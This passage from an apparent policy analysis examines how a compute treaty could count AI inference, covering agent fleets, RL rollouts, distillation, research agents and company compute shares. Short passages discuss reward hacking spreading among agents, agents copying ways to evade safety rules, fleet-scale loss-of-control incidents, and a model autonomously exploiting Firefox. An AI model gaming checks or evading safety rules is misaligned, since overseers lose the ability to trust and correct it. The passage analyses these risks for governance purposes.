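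An account can count the same compute twice. Suppose a state's stock can run 100 copies of a model with ordinary thinking, or one copy with 100 times as much. A cautious drafter might enter the 100 copies as the state's capacity for mass action, then multiply by 100 because its models could think for so much longer. The entry would be 10,000, although the stock can do only 100 units of work. A treaty body has to choose a point on the trade-off, or decide which use of the stock worries it most and count only that. The choice affects the result because states with similar peak capability can differ in fleet size. A small country with a strong model can run long thinking on a few tasks but can never field a large fleet.

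### Does twice the fleet bring twice the risk?

The case for counting fleets is that agents supply labour, and the need for human labour limits some catastrophes today. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked without human help, using security fixes that developers had published but users had not yet received. The same delay affects phones, routers and other browsers, so someone with $1 million could pay for about a thousand such attempts, whereas a human team would first need a thousand times as many experts.

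Adding agents would bring smaller returns at some point, because doubling the fleet doubles the damage only while there are more weak targets than agents to attack them. A working attack on Firefox threatens everyone who runs the affected version, so a second group of agents that finds the same vulnerability adds nothing. GLM 5.3 failed to produce a working attack on Chrome, and a thousand copies of a model may be no better than one at a task the model can't do.

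Fleets can also add to the risk of losing control of AI systems, through plain arithmetic. Suppose each agent has a one-in-a-billion chance per day of causing a serious incident. A fleet of 33 million would produce one about once a month, and a fleet of 171 million about once every six days. If the agents fail independently, risk rises in proportion to their number. Copies of one model share the same parameters, however, so an input that misleads one of them will probably mislead many. The long-run average is the same in that case, but the incidents arrive in clusters, and ten thousand agents failing on one afternoon would be much harder to contain than the same failures spread over years. (Agents that work on building better AI add a further kind of risk, since what they produce is a more capable model.)

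Supervision has to grow as well. Thirty-three million agents writing 26 words a second would produce more than 850 million words every second. At an ordinary reading speed of four words a second, more than 200 million people would have to read around the clock to keep up. Only other models can watch a fleet of that size, and they use inference compute too. A rule that counts every unit of inference against states would also count monitoring, giving them a slight incentive to do without it.

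Part of the case against counting fleets is that most agents do ordinary work, such as writing programs and answering customers, and some repair flaws that others could exploit. If harm rose in any simple way with the number of agents, the increase should be starting to show. At the growth rate Li measured, world capacity for agent work would have risen by almost half between June and September 2026. Polls of US adults in those two months, reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, found no detectable rise in the share who had experienced a cyber incident.

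This is useful evidence about everyday harm, but it can't settle the larger question. Three months is a short time, and an adult answering a poll might never learn of an intrusion at a bank or a power company. A treaty on catastrophic risk also covers events too rare to appear in any poll. The risk of those events may depend mainly on how many agents a government, a criminal group or a malfunctioning system could direct at one goal. A state's total fleet is an upper limit on that number, but is usually much larger.

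### Agents in groups

All of this treats agents as separate workers whose risks add up. Agents that work together may also influence one another. If they do, a risk such as reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the check that decides its score without doing the work, would depend on how the operator connects the agents as well as on how many there are.

Suppose, with invented rates, that an agent cheats on 1% of tasks when it works alone and on 30% once it has seen a teammate get away with cheating. A thousand agents with one task each would then cheat about 10 times if none had seen this happen and about 300 times if all had, even though the number of agents and chips is the same in both cases.

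If agents influence each other this way, simply adding up their individual risks would give the wrong total, and the size of the error would depend on the network. If each agent deals with only a handful of others however large the fleet becomes, contact raises the risk per agent, but the total still grows roughly in line with fleet size. An account could therefore still scale risk with the number of agents. It would be worse if each cheat led, on average, to more than one other. A single case could then spread through everything connected to it, and a larger network would have both more first cases and more agents for each one to reach. Until most of the network was affected, doubling its size could quadruple the number of cheats. Cheating on a task is far less serious than a catastrophe, but an agent that copies a teammate's shortcut might also copy a teammate's way of evading a safety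 rule.

Agents working in a team might also check their work less carefully than one agent would alone. Psychologists use the term "diffusion of responsibility" for the way people in a group each leave a problem to the others. If agents did the same, operators could not rely on a large fleet to catch its own mistakes. Operators could try making one agent in each team responsible for safety.

Assigning responsibility for safety would take little computing power, so it would barely show in an account. Two states could run the same models on identical chips and still differ in risk because only one state's operators had assigned that responsibility. Fleet size would still give a fair estimate of each state's share of the risk if operators everywhere connected and supervised their agents in much the same way, but fleets already clearly differ. Millions of agents working on a shared project inside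 one company have far more contact with one another than millions that each serve a separate customer. If bad habits spread by contact, the agents on the shared project are the more dangerous group, but an account in chips or tokens would enter the same figure for both.

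## Inference that is used to build the next model

AI developers run their models on a large scale before any customer uses them. The models attempt practice problems, write training data for their successors and help researchers with code. An engineer would call most of this inference, but its purpose is to make a better model. A treaty that counts training compute but not inference compute has to specify whether this work counts, and the choice can change a developer's compute total several-fold.

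### Practice attempts

In reinforcement learning, inference and training alternate. The developer gives the model a problem, such as writing a program, and the model generates several attempts, called rollouts. Tests or another model score each attempt. The developer's software then adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring attempts become more likely, and the updated model starts on the next batch of problems. Generating the rollouts is inference, and only the adjustment changes the model.

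By the approximations used earlier, generating a token takes about 2N FLOP and training on it about 6N. If the developer generates k tokens for each one it trains on, the share of the arithmetic that is inference is

2k ÷ (2k + 6) = k ÷ (k + 3)

If the model learns once from every rollout, k is 1 and the inference share is 25%. The share rises when the developer discards rollouts. A common method learns by comparing several attempts at the same problem, so it learns nothing when all of them fail. Suppose a model succeeds 2% of the time and makes eight attempts at each problem. All eight will fail on about 85% of the problems, so the developer generates roughly 6.7 tokens for every one used in training, and the inference share is 69%. On problems the model solves half the time, the share is close to 25% again. Training on the same rollouts several times lowers the share further.

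Rollouts take up a larger share of chip time than of arithmetic. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that chips reach 15% to 35% of their rated speed in pre-training and considerably less in reinforcement learning, which they call inference-heavy. If chips ran at 5% of rated speed while generating rollouts and 25% while updating the model, generation would take more than 60% of the time even if it were only a quarter of the arithmetic. This calculation uses assumed rates, and leading developers rarely publish the real split. An account that treated rollouts differently from updates would therefore have to rely on figures that only the developers have.

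Ord puts the post-training of Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 10^26 FLOP, and cites a report that xAI used roughly as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. If most of that post-training was reinforcement learning, and a quarter of the reinforcement learning compute was used for rollouts, the rollouts alone would have used about twice the European compute threshold.

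### Data that models write

Developers also use models to write training text for later models. In mathematics and programming, Ord suggests, a reasoning model could generate a large number of proofs and programs, which the developer could test automatically before adding the best to the pre-training data. For essays, a model could write many drafts, edit them heavily and grade the results. It could also read through existing human text and remove the poor material. Developers do this because good data is scarce. The internet holds about 30 times as much text as OpenAI used to pre-train GPT-4, but much of it is low quality.

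The formula for rollouts applies here too. If the developer keeps one proof in ten and trains a model of the same size on it once, k is 10 and inference makes up 77% of the arithmetic. If the model that writes the proofs has five times as many active parameters as the model trained on them, the effective k is 50 and inference makes up 94%.

Distillation is a special case in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's answers. Suppose the teacher reasons for 10,000 tokens before each 500-token answer, and a student of the same size trains on the answers alone. The teacher generates 21 tokens for every token the student learns from, so inference makes up 88% of the total compute. If the student learned perfectly, though it won't in practice, it could answer similar questions with 500 tokens instead of 10,500. Because the reasoning was done in advance, each later request would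 use about 95% less compute. An account that counted inference for customers but not for training data would record this as a large fall in the developer's activity, although the service was just as capable.

Distillation can also make a model look smaller in an account than it is. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimate in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that building on an existing model can reduce training compute by up to a factor of ten. They recommend that regulators allow for this reduction when comparing a reused model with a threshold.

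This inference can take very little compute. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese company MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation. If each exchange ran to 1,000 tokens and the model had 100 billion active parameters, the extraction took about 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP. The 10,000 H100s in the earlier example could do that in eleven minutes. No weighting of FLOP would make such a small entry reflect what a student model might gain from it, so a treaty meant to address distillation needs a separate rule, such as a duty to report large-scale copying.

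### Amplify, distil, repeat

A developer can also repeat distillation in a loop. In Ord's account, the developer amplifies a model by giving it much more inference compute, trains a new model to produce the amplified model's answers without the extra compute, and then amplifies the new model. If each round keeps most of the gain, the models could improve a long way without further human data.

DeepMind used inference to build each new version of AlphaGo Zero, its program for the board game Go. It started with a network whose parameters were random. Two copies of the network played 25,000 games against each other. Before each move, they searched through possible continuations, calling the network thousands of times. This search produced better moves than the network's first guess. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and the eventual winner, and repeated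 the process with the improved version.

After 36 hours the program was stronger than the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and within 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to none. It levelled off after 40 days and 29 million games, or about 1,160 rounds. The final network was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without. The rating without search is more relevant here because it shows how much of the search's skill the network had learned.

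Almost all the computation in that loop was inference. If each board position took 1,000 calls to the network and was then used once as a training example, k would be 1,000 and inference would make up 99.7% of the arithmetic. Counting only parameter updates would then have captured about a three-hundredth of the computation in one of the strongest training programmes of its time. This is the clearest reason to count rollouts as training compute, however a treaty treats inference run for customers.

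It is less clear that the loop works for language models. Ord lists several ways it could fail. Distillation might reach a plateau after a few rounds, or need a larger model each time, or the rounds might take too long. The loop might also work only where a computer can check the answer, as it can in Go, so AlphaGo Zero never had to learn from a mistaken verdict. When Ord wrote in October 2025, no company was known to have made the full loop work with a language model, but Ord cites reports that OpenAI trained o3 partly on data from many runs of o1, which would be one round.

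If the loop worked, each round could be much shorter than the gap between major pre-training runs. A treaty body that settled shares once a year might then find that a developer had gone through several generations of models since the last count.

### What the European total includes

The EU AI Act's training total includes the compute used for synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. This is based on a recital, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, that counts computation used in activities intended to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment. Ord reads the rule the same way and concludes that a model developed with heavy inference during training would cross the 10^25 threshold, because the inference counts toward it.

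Whether inference compute qualifies therefore depends on its purpose. Rollouts qualify because the developer generates them to improve the model. On a natural reading, rollouts that the developer discards also qualify, since generating them was part of the same activity. Testing a finished model for dangerous abilities does not improve it, so that compute should not count. A conversation with a customer is harder to classify if the developer later adds it to the training data, because the model originally generated the text to answer a question.

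The Act totals computation separately for each model, which causes a problem when one model is used to train another. Pistillo and Villalobos, writing before the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied, found it unclear whether the computation used to build a teacher model counts toward the student's total when the teacher is below the threshold. Suppose a developer runs ten rounds of amplification and distillation, starts each with a fresh network, and uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP per round to generate data and train. If the computation used to build the teacher doesn't count, each model is at half the threshold even though the series has used five times the threshold. A national account can avoid this by adding up all computation done in a year, regardless of which model it was for.

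Another limit is that, according to Ord, the threshold leads to oversight only when a developer places the model on the European market. A company could therefore improve its best models for some time before anyone outside the company knew. This delay matters more for a treaty, which would be meant to measure what a country's developers can already do, than for a law about products.

### Final runs and research budgets

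Rollouts are part of the run that produces a finished model, but most development spending goes to other work. Denain and Wu compared the cost of final training runs, including post-training, with total spending on research and development (R&D) compute at OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. For OpenAI, they used an earlier Epoch AI estimate. For MiniMax and Z.ai, they took R&D spending from the companies' stock-market listing documents and estimated the cost of the final runs from the size of the published models.

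| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Final runs, share of R&D | Final runs, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax | Oct 2024 to Sept 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models the companies never released. Some of it was inference and some was small-scale training, and the figures don't separate the two.

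These figures are also less precise than they look. One video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost, and the estimate for that model ranges from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%, though Denain and Wu treat that as a lower bound because they could not also remove Hailuo's research costs. The Z.ai figure covers only rented computing, so the company's true R&D total is probably higher.

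These are shares of spending, and shares of FLOP would be different. Chips do less arithmetic per dollar in research than in a final run, because they sit idle between experiments and some jobs fail. If research got half as much arithmetic per dollar as final runs, final runs would still make up only about 17% of OpenAI's R&D FLOP.

An account based on released models' training runs would therefore miss most of the work that produced those models. The table suggests that the fraction missed would differ between countries, which would distort their shares. MiniMax and Z.ai together account for 11% of the three companies' spending on final runs but 7% of their spending on R&D, so counting final runs alone would raise the Chinese share by more than half.

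A plausible reason for a gap in that direction is that a company behind the frontier can learn from others which ideas work, skip many experiments and put more of its budget into the final run. Denain and Wu find that MiniMax fits this explanation but Z.ai doesn't, and they regard three companies as too few to decide. If later data supports it, an account of final runs alone would count too much against followers and too little against the countries that do the exploring. A treaty concerned with who reaches a dangerous capability first would need the opposite emphasis.

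### Agents on the research staff

Models now also do part of the research. A coding agent that repairs a training pipeline does a job that an engineer would otherwise do, although it generates no training data and changes no parameters.

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that in mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 worth of agent time a day, at the prices customers pay. One researcher in ten used more than $7,000 worth a day. Until June, the agents' total running time had been less than the researchers' working time. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every eight-hour day of human work.

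By October, the median was $2,400 a day and the agents' running time was 5.7 workdays per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), a summary of OpenAI's November report. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) gives $23,000 a day for the heaviest users. The rise from $600 to $2,400 in about two months fits the trend that Emberson found in the earlier data in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

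Some of the growth may come from higher prices. The programmer Willison (2026) guesses that the jump in late July came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If that model costs more per token, the value of usage could rise faster than the computation behind it. But token counts were growing strongly even before then. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025.

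In October, the agents completed without human help an estimated 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the increase may have come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate, rather than from the models improving. Success rates also vary widely by type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

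The effect of all this on the pace of progress is harder to measure. The evaluator METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. The Rundown AI points out that METR ran no controlled experiment, and that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative. Staff interviewed at OpenAI credited agents with helping to produce key ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, but still criticised the agents' judgment about research.

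These agents would so far be a small entry in an account. A research organisation of 1,000 people who each use $2,400 of inference a day would use $600 million over 250 working days at list prices. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI's compute spending is growing about threefold a year. If its R&D spending has grown at the same rate, it would have risen from $5 billion in 2024 to about $45 billion in 2026, and the agents would account for a little over 1% of it, or less at cost price. But if their use kept doubling every month, that share would reach about 11% after three months and 85% after six. Growth at that rate has to stop soon, because the agents would otherwise take the chips needed for the experiments they are supposed to help with.

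The calculation also understates what research agents contribute. An agent that finds a flaw in a training run may use a few dollars' worth of tokens and save millions of dollars in chip time.

### Where development ends

A treaty could draw the boundary of "development" in three places.

| Boundary | What it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Final run | Pre-training and post-training of released models, with their rollouts | Leaves out most R&D computation and every unreleased model |
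| All model-making | Final runs plus experiments, synthetic data, distillation and failed runs | Depends on developers' records of what each job was for |
| All internal use | Everything except service to outside customers, so research agents too | Includes safety monitoring and ordinary office work |

The final training run is the easiest to define because it has a start, an end and a named model as its output. It is also the easiest to shrink, since a developer could move work elsewhere by generating more data beforehand or by distilling from a model it never releases.

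Researchers readily move computation when a rule covers only part of it, as OpenAI's records show. In August 2026, the company restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments. Over the next week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Allocation to other models rose enough to offset about 85% of the fall, so the total hardly changed. Nobody was trying to evade a treaty, but a state whose treaty duties depended on one category of computation could make the same kind of shift and would have a stronger motive to do so.

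Counting all model-making removes most of the incentive to move work from one stage of development to another, because the work stays in the total. It also comes closest to measuring how much effort a country puts into more capable models, which is what the treaty is meant to track. Its weakness is that inspectors would need to know why a cluster was generating tokens. Whether they can recognise rollouts from outside is a separate technical problem.

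Counting all internal use avoids some of those questions, since an inspector need only separate outside customers from everyone else. But the total becomes less relevant because it includes legal work such as contracts, which have little to do with catastrophic risk. Johnston and colleagues found that the median employee in a legal role at OpenAI generated 13 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. A more serious drawback is that any count of all inference penalizes monitoring. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored, according to The Rundown AI. The treaty would have to exempt monitoring and then check that developers weren't passing off other work as monitoring.

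Research agents are the hardest case between these two boundaries. They turn computing power directly into progress on the next model, which an account of development is supposed to capture. There is some reason to leave them out, since no one proposes to count a country's human researchers, but a country with enough chips can double its agents in a month, which it can't do with human researchers.

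On present figures, counting all model-making instead of only final runs raises a developer's total, measured in spending, by a factor of four to ten. Adding research agents changes it by a percent or two. A treaty drafted today would therefore lose little accuracy if it counted all model-making in the total and recorded research agents on a separate line. Companies that track agent use per researcher, as OpenAI does, could fill in that line from existing records, and the treaty body could add it to the total once it was large enough to affect the shares.

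## How much computing goes to inference

Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, after giving R&D the larger share in 2024. This is one of a handful of estimates that start from a company's own finances. All of them count running models for customers and users as inference, and count producing rollouts and synthetic data for the next model as R&D.

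| Company | Period | R&D compute | Inference compute | Inference share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | about $1.8 billion | 26% |
| OpenAI | 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| MiniMax | January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Z.ai | January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

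The OpenAI rows are based on press reports of its total cloud bill, which was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI puts R&D at about half of the 2025 bill. For 2024, the inference figure is the total bill minus Epoch AI's earlier R&D estimate of $5 billion. On these figures, R&D spending rose by about 60% from 2024 to 2025, while inference spending more than quadrupled.

Epoch AI based its Anthropic figures on reporting by The Information. Anthropic expected revenue of $4.5 billion for 2025 and a gross margin of 40%, so serving customers cost the other 60%, or $2.7 billion. It reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training. These figures were projections from December 2025, and the $2.7 billion may include some non-computing costs, such as customer support.

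The MiniMax and Z.ai rows are the most reliable because they come from the companies' listing documents, though both companies are tiny compared with the American ones. The R&D total for MiniMax covers nine months, but Denain and Wu give almost the same total ($141 million) for a full year, so one of the two periods is probably wrong. If the nine-month figure should be a quarter lower, MiniMax's inference share would be 26%.

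The two American rows for 2025 treat cloud companies differently. The table leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which OpenAI doesn't pay for. Epoch AI thinks these may equal up to 25% of OpenAI's own fleet, which would raise OpenAI's inference share to 60%. The table includes the chips that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to serve Claude, which Anthropic pays for. They make up roughly 10% of Anthropic's total, and without them its inference share would drop to 33%. Whether such chips are counted for both companies or for neither, OpenAI used a much larger part of its compute for inference than Anthropic did.

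### Totals for 2026

The 2026 figures are large totals without a comparable split. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute. If half of that goes to R&D again, the R&D budget will be about $25 billion, well below the $45 billion implied by threefold growth from 2024. A $600 million bill for research agents would then be about 2.4% of R&D compute instead of a little over 1%.

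Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, including $9.9 billion in the third quarter. Sacra, a research firm that follows technology companies, points out that this total covers more than serving customers. Revenue gives some idea of how the total might divide. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and Sacra's ratio of revenue to compute expense implies another $17 billion in the third quarter.

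At the 2025 gross margin of 40%, serving those customers would have cost about $20 billion, which is more than the whole compute bill. The margin must have risen, unless much of the cost of serving customers was not compute. If the margin rose to 60% and the remaining revenue all went to inference compute, inference was 71% of the compute bill. With a 70% margin, its share would be 53%, and with an 80% margin, 35%. Anthropic's customers clearly use far more inference than they did in 2025, but the totals alone don't show whether inference has overtaken R&D.

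### One fleet, several shares

All of these are shares of spending. A treaty that counted chips, electricity or operations would get different shares from the same companies.

Suppose a developer trains on 10,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips and serves customers on 20,000 older H100s. The table uses Epoch AI's figures for the speed and power of each chip, and rental prices of $3.30 an hour for a GB200 and $1.30 for an H100 from a 2025 survey by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The last row assumes that training reaches 35% of the chips' rated speed and inference 10%.

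| Measure | Training | Inference | Inference share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 10,000 | 20,000 | 67% |
| Power | 20.9 MW | 29.1 MW | 58% |
| Rated speed (H100-equivalents) | 25,300 | 20,000 | 44% |
| Rental cost per hour | $33,000 | $26,000 | 44% |
| Operations (H100s at full speed) | 8,855 | 2,000 | 18% |

Someone could correctly report inference as two-thirds of this developer's computing or as less than a fifth, depending on the measure. The older chips use more power for the same rated speed, which raises inference's share of electricity. Its share of operations is low mostly because chips wait on memory while generating text. If the developer served customers on its newest chips, the first two shares would fall, but the gap between rated speed and operations would remain. At the same two rates, a fleet split evenly by rated speed, as OpenAI's roughly was, would do only 22%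 of its operations for inference.

Comparisons between companies also depend on the measure used. Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's, but its data-centre power at the end of the year was about 74% of OpenAI's, and its capacity in H100-equivalents about 68%. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its Google and Amazon chips. The figure for Anthropic's power comes from an OpenAI memo to investors, which is not a neutral source.

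For OpenAI, the measures agree more closely. Epoch AI converted the company's disclosed 1.9 gigawatts into chips, using the mix that Nvidia was selling at the time, and got 1.74 million H100-equivalents (90% interval 1.25 to 2.19 million). An estimate from the cloud bill and rental prices gave 1.64 million. Both methods estimate the whole fleet, but the split between R&D and inference is based only on spending. The statement that OpenAI used about 900,000 H100-equivalents for R&D therefore assumes that a unit of rated speed cost the same for both.

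### What the rest of the world's chips do

The developers that dominate discussion of AI risk probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The later explorer gives central estimates for the five largest:

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
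| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The estimates for the five developers add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chip companies had sold about 20 million by then, but some were not yet installed. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were operating and the five developers had 38% of them. If it takes six months, 12 million were operating and the share is 51%. The 51% is a little too high, because a longer delay would also lower the estimates for Google and Meta, which Epoch AI derives from the chips those companies bought.

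Google and Meta each own far more AI chips than their AI laboratories use. Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025. Google Cloud rents chips to outside customers, including Anthropic, and runs DeepMind's Gemini models for businesses. Epoch AI's central guess is that DeepMind's research and products used 46% of Google's operating chips, with a plausible range of 32% to 67%.

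At Meta, the main competing use is recommendation systems, which choose the posts and advertisements to show people. These are large models with the same basic design as language models, and Meta trains them on thousands of chips. Analysts estimate that these systems used roughly half of Meta's chips in 2025, but Meta has never published the figure, and Epoch AI calls its own estimate "vibe-sy".

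Epoch AI doesn't fully break down the remainder, but says some probably goes to smaller language-model developers, companies that run open-weight models, and models for images, sound, biology and robotics. By its central estimates, Google has about 1.8 million H100-equivalents outside the two laboratories and Meta has about 800,000. Subtracting those and the five developers' compute from 16 million leaves more than 7 million, or about 45% of the world's operating AI compute, with no public estimate of what it is used for.

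### How much of it belongs in a risk account

Recommendation systems rank items in a feed. They can't write exploits or work through long tasks as agents, so their operations add nothing to the dangers that justify counting inference in a treaty on catastrophic risk. There is a reasonable case that they harm public life, but addressing that harm would need a different treaty. Including them would mostly raise the totals of countries with large advertising companies.

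Meta's recommendation systems probably used more computing power at the end of 2025 than SpaceXAI had in total. A company can also repurpose its chips fairly quickly. In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data centre, about 280,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic. If a treaty exempted chips because of their current use, a state could keep a very large reserve outside the account and move it to frontier AI within months. It would be safer to count such chips in the national stock but exclude their operations from any inference total.

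The account should include inference by smaller developers and companies that host open models. This inference can matter for risk because anyone with enough chips can run a fleet of agents on downloaded weights, such as those of GLM 5.3, the model that broke into Firefox. An account that covered only the five largest developers would miss this inference, though it would be much easier to keep. No one can decide whether to count chips rented to cloud customers until someone finds out what the customers are doing with them.

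### Where "two-thirds" comes from

A common claim is that inference now takes two-thirds of all AI compute. *Inference is Accelerating* (2026), a report by the investment firm Activant Capital, states this as a present fact and puts the 2023 share at one-third. The consultancy Deloitte gave the same two figures in an earlier forecast, which predicted one-third in 2023, half in 2025 and roughly two-thirds in 2026.

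Deloitte cites only one source for the sequence, *Scaling AI without breaking the grid*, a January 2025 World Economic Forum article by Rodrigo Liang, the chief executive of the chip company SambaNova. Liang put training ahead of inference by about two to one in 2023, reported an "emerging consensus" that the two would be about equal in 2025, and expected inference to lead by a growing margin after that. Liang gives no data for these claims and never mentions two-thirds. Deloitte's 2026 figure looks like an extension of Liang's first two points. SambaNova sells hardware for running models, so Liang had a commercial interest in the prediction.

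Other forecasts disagree about when inference overtakes training by almost a decade:

- Futurum Group's *Inference Climbs to 71.7% of AI Platforms Infrastructure Spend by 2030* (2026) puts parity in 2024 and inference at 58.6% in 2025. It measures revenue from managed AI services, so it misses the chips a developer uses to train its own models.
- McKinsey's *The future of AI workloads* measures data-centre power. It has inference at 20.9 gigawatts and training at 23.1 in 2025, a 48% share for inference. At its stated growth rates the two would be equal in 2026, and inference would reach only 60% by 2030.
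- ABI Research's *Inside the Fast-Rising AI Inference Market* (2026) expects the crossover by 2033. The underlying forecast, ABI Research's *Cloud AI External Workload Capacity Consumption by Type* (2026), covers only external cloud workloads.

All of these figures come from commercial models whose inputs are mostly private. They can suggest where to look, but a treaty body couldn't use them to set a country's duties. Activant also reports that more than half of the fleet of CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, now runs inference. That is a more specific lead, because an inspector could check it against CoreWeave's records.

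The fleet estimates leave much room for disagreement. Suppose the five largest developers split their 6.1 million H100-equivalents evenly between inference and other work at the end of 2025. Inference's share of global computing would then be 19% if none of the world's other operating chips did inference, and 81% if all of them did. The two-thirds share that people repeat as a statistic is so far only a forecast. For it to be correct, about 77% of the chips outside the five developers would have to be running inference. That is quite possible, especially with recommendation systems included, but nobody has published measurements that confirm it. The figure might also be right for 2026 and wrong for 2025, because agents have spread so quickly.

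### Chips designed for inference

If different chips did training and inference, an inspector could estimate the split by counting each type. The market is moving partly in that direction. Deloitte estimates that sales of chips optimised for inference exceeded $20 billion in 2025 and will reach $50 billion or more in 2026, compared with $200 billion or more for general AI chips. The makers don't publish their sales, so Deloitte had to estimate these figures.

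Designers save money on these chips by leaving out what a particular stage of inference doesn't need. Prefill doesn't need memory as fast as text generation does, so one recent Nvidia chip for prefill uses ordinary graphics memory instead of the expensive high-bandwidth kind. In December 2025 Nvidia paid $20 billion for the technology of Groq, which designs chips that produce tokens with very little delay. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has suggested giving such work about a quarter of the compute in a cluster.

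On Deloitte's figures, inference chips would make up about 20% of AI chip spending in 2026. If these chips ran only inference, its share of new spending would be at least 20%, and higher if general chips do most of the computing for inference, as Deloitte expects. But 20% is not a reliable minimum, because developers can also use inference chips to generate rollouts, which an account might class as R&D, and some companies on Deloitte's list, including Google and Amazon, also make chips that developers train on. Amazon's Trainium2 probably supplied about half of Anthropic's power capacity at the end of 2025, a year in which Anthropic spent 60% of its compute budget on R&D.

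Specialised chips also affect measurements of inference's share. A cheaper chip lowers inference's share of spending even if it produces the same number of tokens. The prefill design raises inference's share of electricity use. Deloitte reports that a rack of these chips needs 370 kilowatts, almost three times as much as the training version. As specialised chips spread, a treaty body could see inference's share rise on one measure and fall on another in the same year.

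### The missing split by country

None of these estimates breaks inference down by country, as a national account would need. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers only developers based in the United States, partly because its researchers know that industry best. The market forecasts give world totals.

The company accounts offer a hint of how counting inference would change national shares. Adding inference to R&D at equal weight would double OpenAI's 2025 total and raise Anthropic's by 66%, compared with 27% for MiniMax and 5% for Z.ai, the two Chinese companies. At least for these four companies, this would shift duties from China towards the United States.

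However, two small companies are a poor sample of China. Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek are missing, and the first two run AI products for very large numbers of people. Z.ai's 5% also leaves out most use of its open models, because anyone who downloads the weights pays for their own computing. That inference may use a lot of computing, but it appears in the accounts of whoever runs the chips, possibly in another country.

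Outsiders can estimate the size of a Chinese data centre more easily than its use. Epoch AI estimates in *Our latest work* that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. To find out how much of that capacity goes to training and how much to inference, an inspector would need evidence of what the chips are running.

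## Telling training from inference inside a data centre

A count of chips can't show whether a data centre is training models or serving users, because the same chips do both. In one 2026 experiment, an Nvidia H200 switched between the two, sometimes training for as little as five seconds at a time. Converting a whole data centre would take longer, since the operator has to load different models and send customers elsewhere, but the loading is quick. A model with 671 billion parameters takes up about 1.3 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, which a 100-gigabit network link can transfer in under two minutes. It therefore seems fair to guess that a large cluster could be converted in hours, although the published experiments involve far smaller systems. An inspector who counts chips once a year would miss any such switch.

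Outside observation doesn't settle whether a data centre is being used for training or inference. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts around the clock, but a load of that size doesn't identify it as an AI site. The data traffic that distinguishes a training cluster stays on its internal network. An inspector needs sensors at the site or the operator's records to learn what the chips are doing.

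### What copies of a model have to exchange

A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so an operator spreads each copy over a group of chips. The chips within a group exchange data constantly during both training and inference, but the traffic between groups differs and can help tell the two apart.

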